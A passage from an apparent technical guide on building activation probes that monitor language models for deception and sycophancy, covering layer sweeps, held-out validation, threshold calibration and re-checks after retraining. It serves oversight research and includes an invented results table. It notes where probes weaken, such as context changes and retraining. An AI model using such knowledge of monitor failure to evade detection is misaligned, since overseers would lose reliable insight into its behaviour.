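The first step is to define what the probe should flag and which similar cases it should not. A sycophancy probe, for example, should not flag agreement with a true claim. The next step is to decide which tokens the probe will read in use, since a layer chosen for the last token may not suit an average over the whole conversation. The prompt format used to choose the layer also has to match the one used in monitoring. When Hollinsworth and colleagues kept the agent's earlier reasoning in Nemotron-3 Nano's context, the AUROC of their probes fell by 0.13 to 0.17, to between 0.47 and 0.60, although the layers hadn't changed.

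**2. Sweeping the layers on several datasets.** The datasets should come from different sources and express the behaviour in different ways. For deception, some should have identical answers in different contexts, and others should have different answers in the same context. If sweeping every layer takes too much compute, six or eight layers spread between about 30% and 90% of the model's depth are a good start. The main measure should be the share of positive examples caught at the false-positive rate the developer can accept, with AUROC as a second curve.

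**3. Selecting on held-out sources.** Each source should be held out in turn, with the probes trained on the rest and every layer tested on the held-out source. A random split of one dataset isn't enough, because both parts share the same shortcuts. One further source should play no part in selection, so that it can provide a fair final estimate.

**4. Prefer a stable band or several layers.** In this invented example, each column gives the percentage of positive examples caught at a false-positive rate of 1% when that source was left out of training:

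| Layer | Source A | Source B | Source C | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 70 | 40 | 45 | 52 | 40 |
| 12 | 98 | 28 | 72 | 66 | 28 |
| 13 | 74 | 42 | 46 | 54 | 42 |
| 18 | 68 | 58 | 60 | 62 | 58 |
| 19 | 70 | 60 | 62 | 64 | 60 |
| 20 | 69 | 59 | 61 | 63 | 59 |

Layer 12 has the highest average score, but it does badly on source B, and the layers next to it have much lower averages. Layer 19 is the better choice because its results are similar across all three sources and at the layers on either side. A developer who can read several layers should also test an average of probes from layers spread across the range where probes work, and a single linear probe trained on the layers' concatenated activations. If neither does better on the held-out sources, the developer should use the single layer.

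**5. The threshold should be set on separate data.** It should apply to the final score, after any averaging over layers. If six layers each had their own threshold with a 1% false-positive rate, and any of them could trigger an alarm, the combined rate could be as high as 6%. The data should include many ordinary conversations as well as harmless ones that resemble the target. With 1,000 harmless examples, a 1% rate means about ten false alarms, give or take three, and a 0.1% rate means only one, which is too few to set a threshold.

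The threshold also depends on how serious each kind of mistake is. Kramár and colleagues chose theirs using validation data from different sources than the test data. They gave false alarms on ordinary traffic a weight of 50, missed attacks a weight of 5, and false alarms on harmless cybersecurity questions a weight of 2. The recall figures in *Telling FIBS* use thresholds set on the test steps, so a deployed version would probably miss its target rate.

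**6. Repeat after the model is retrained.** Further training can change the activations even if the architecture stays the same. After Haralambiev trained the liar on its narrow task, its activations at layer 31 had a cosine similarity of 0.90 with the original model's. The developer should first run the old probe and threshold on the new model with the same held-out sources. If the false-positive rate has changed but the probe ranks examples as well as before, a new threshold may be enough. If the ranking is worse, the developer should retrain the probes and sweep the layers again. The developer should also run the first check after changing the system prompt or chat format.
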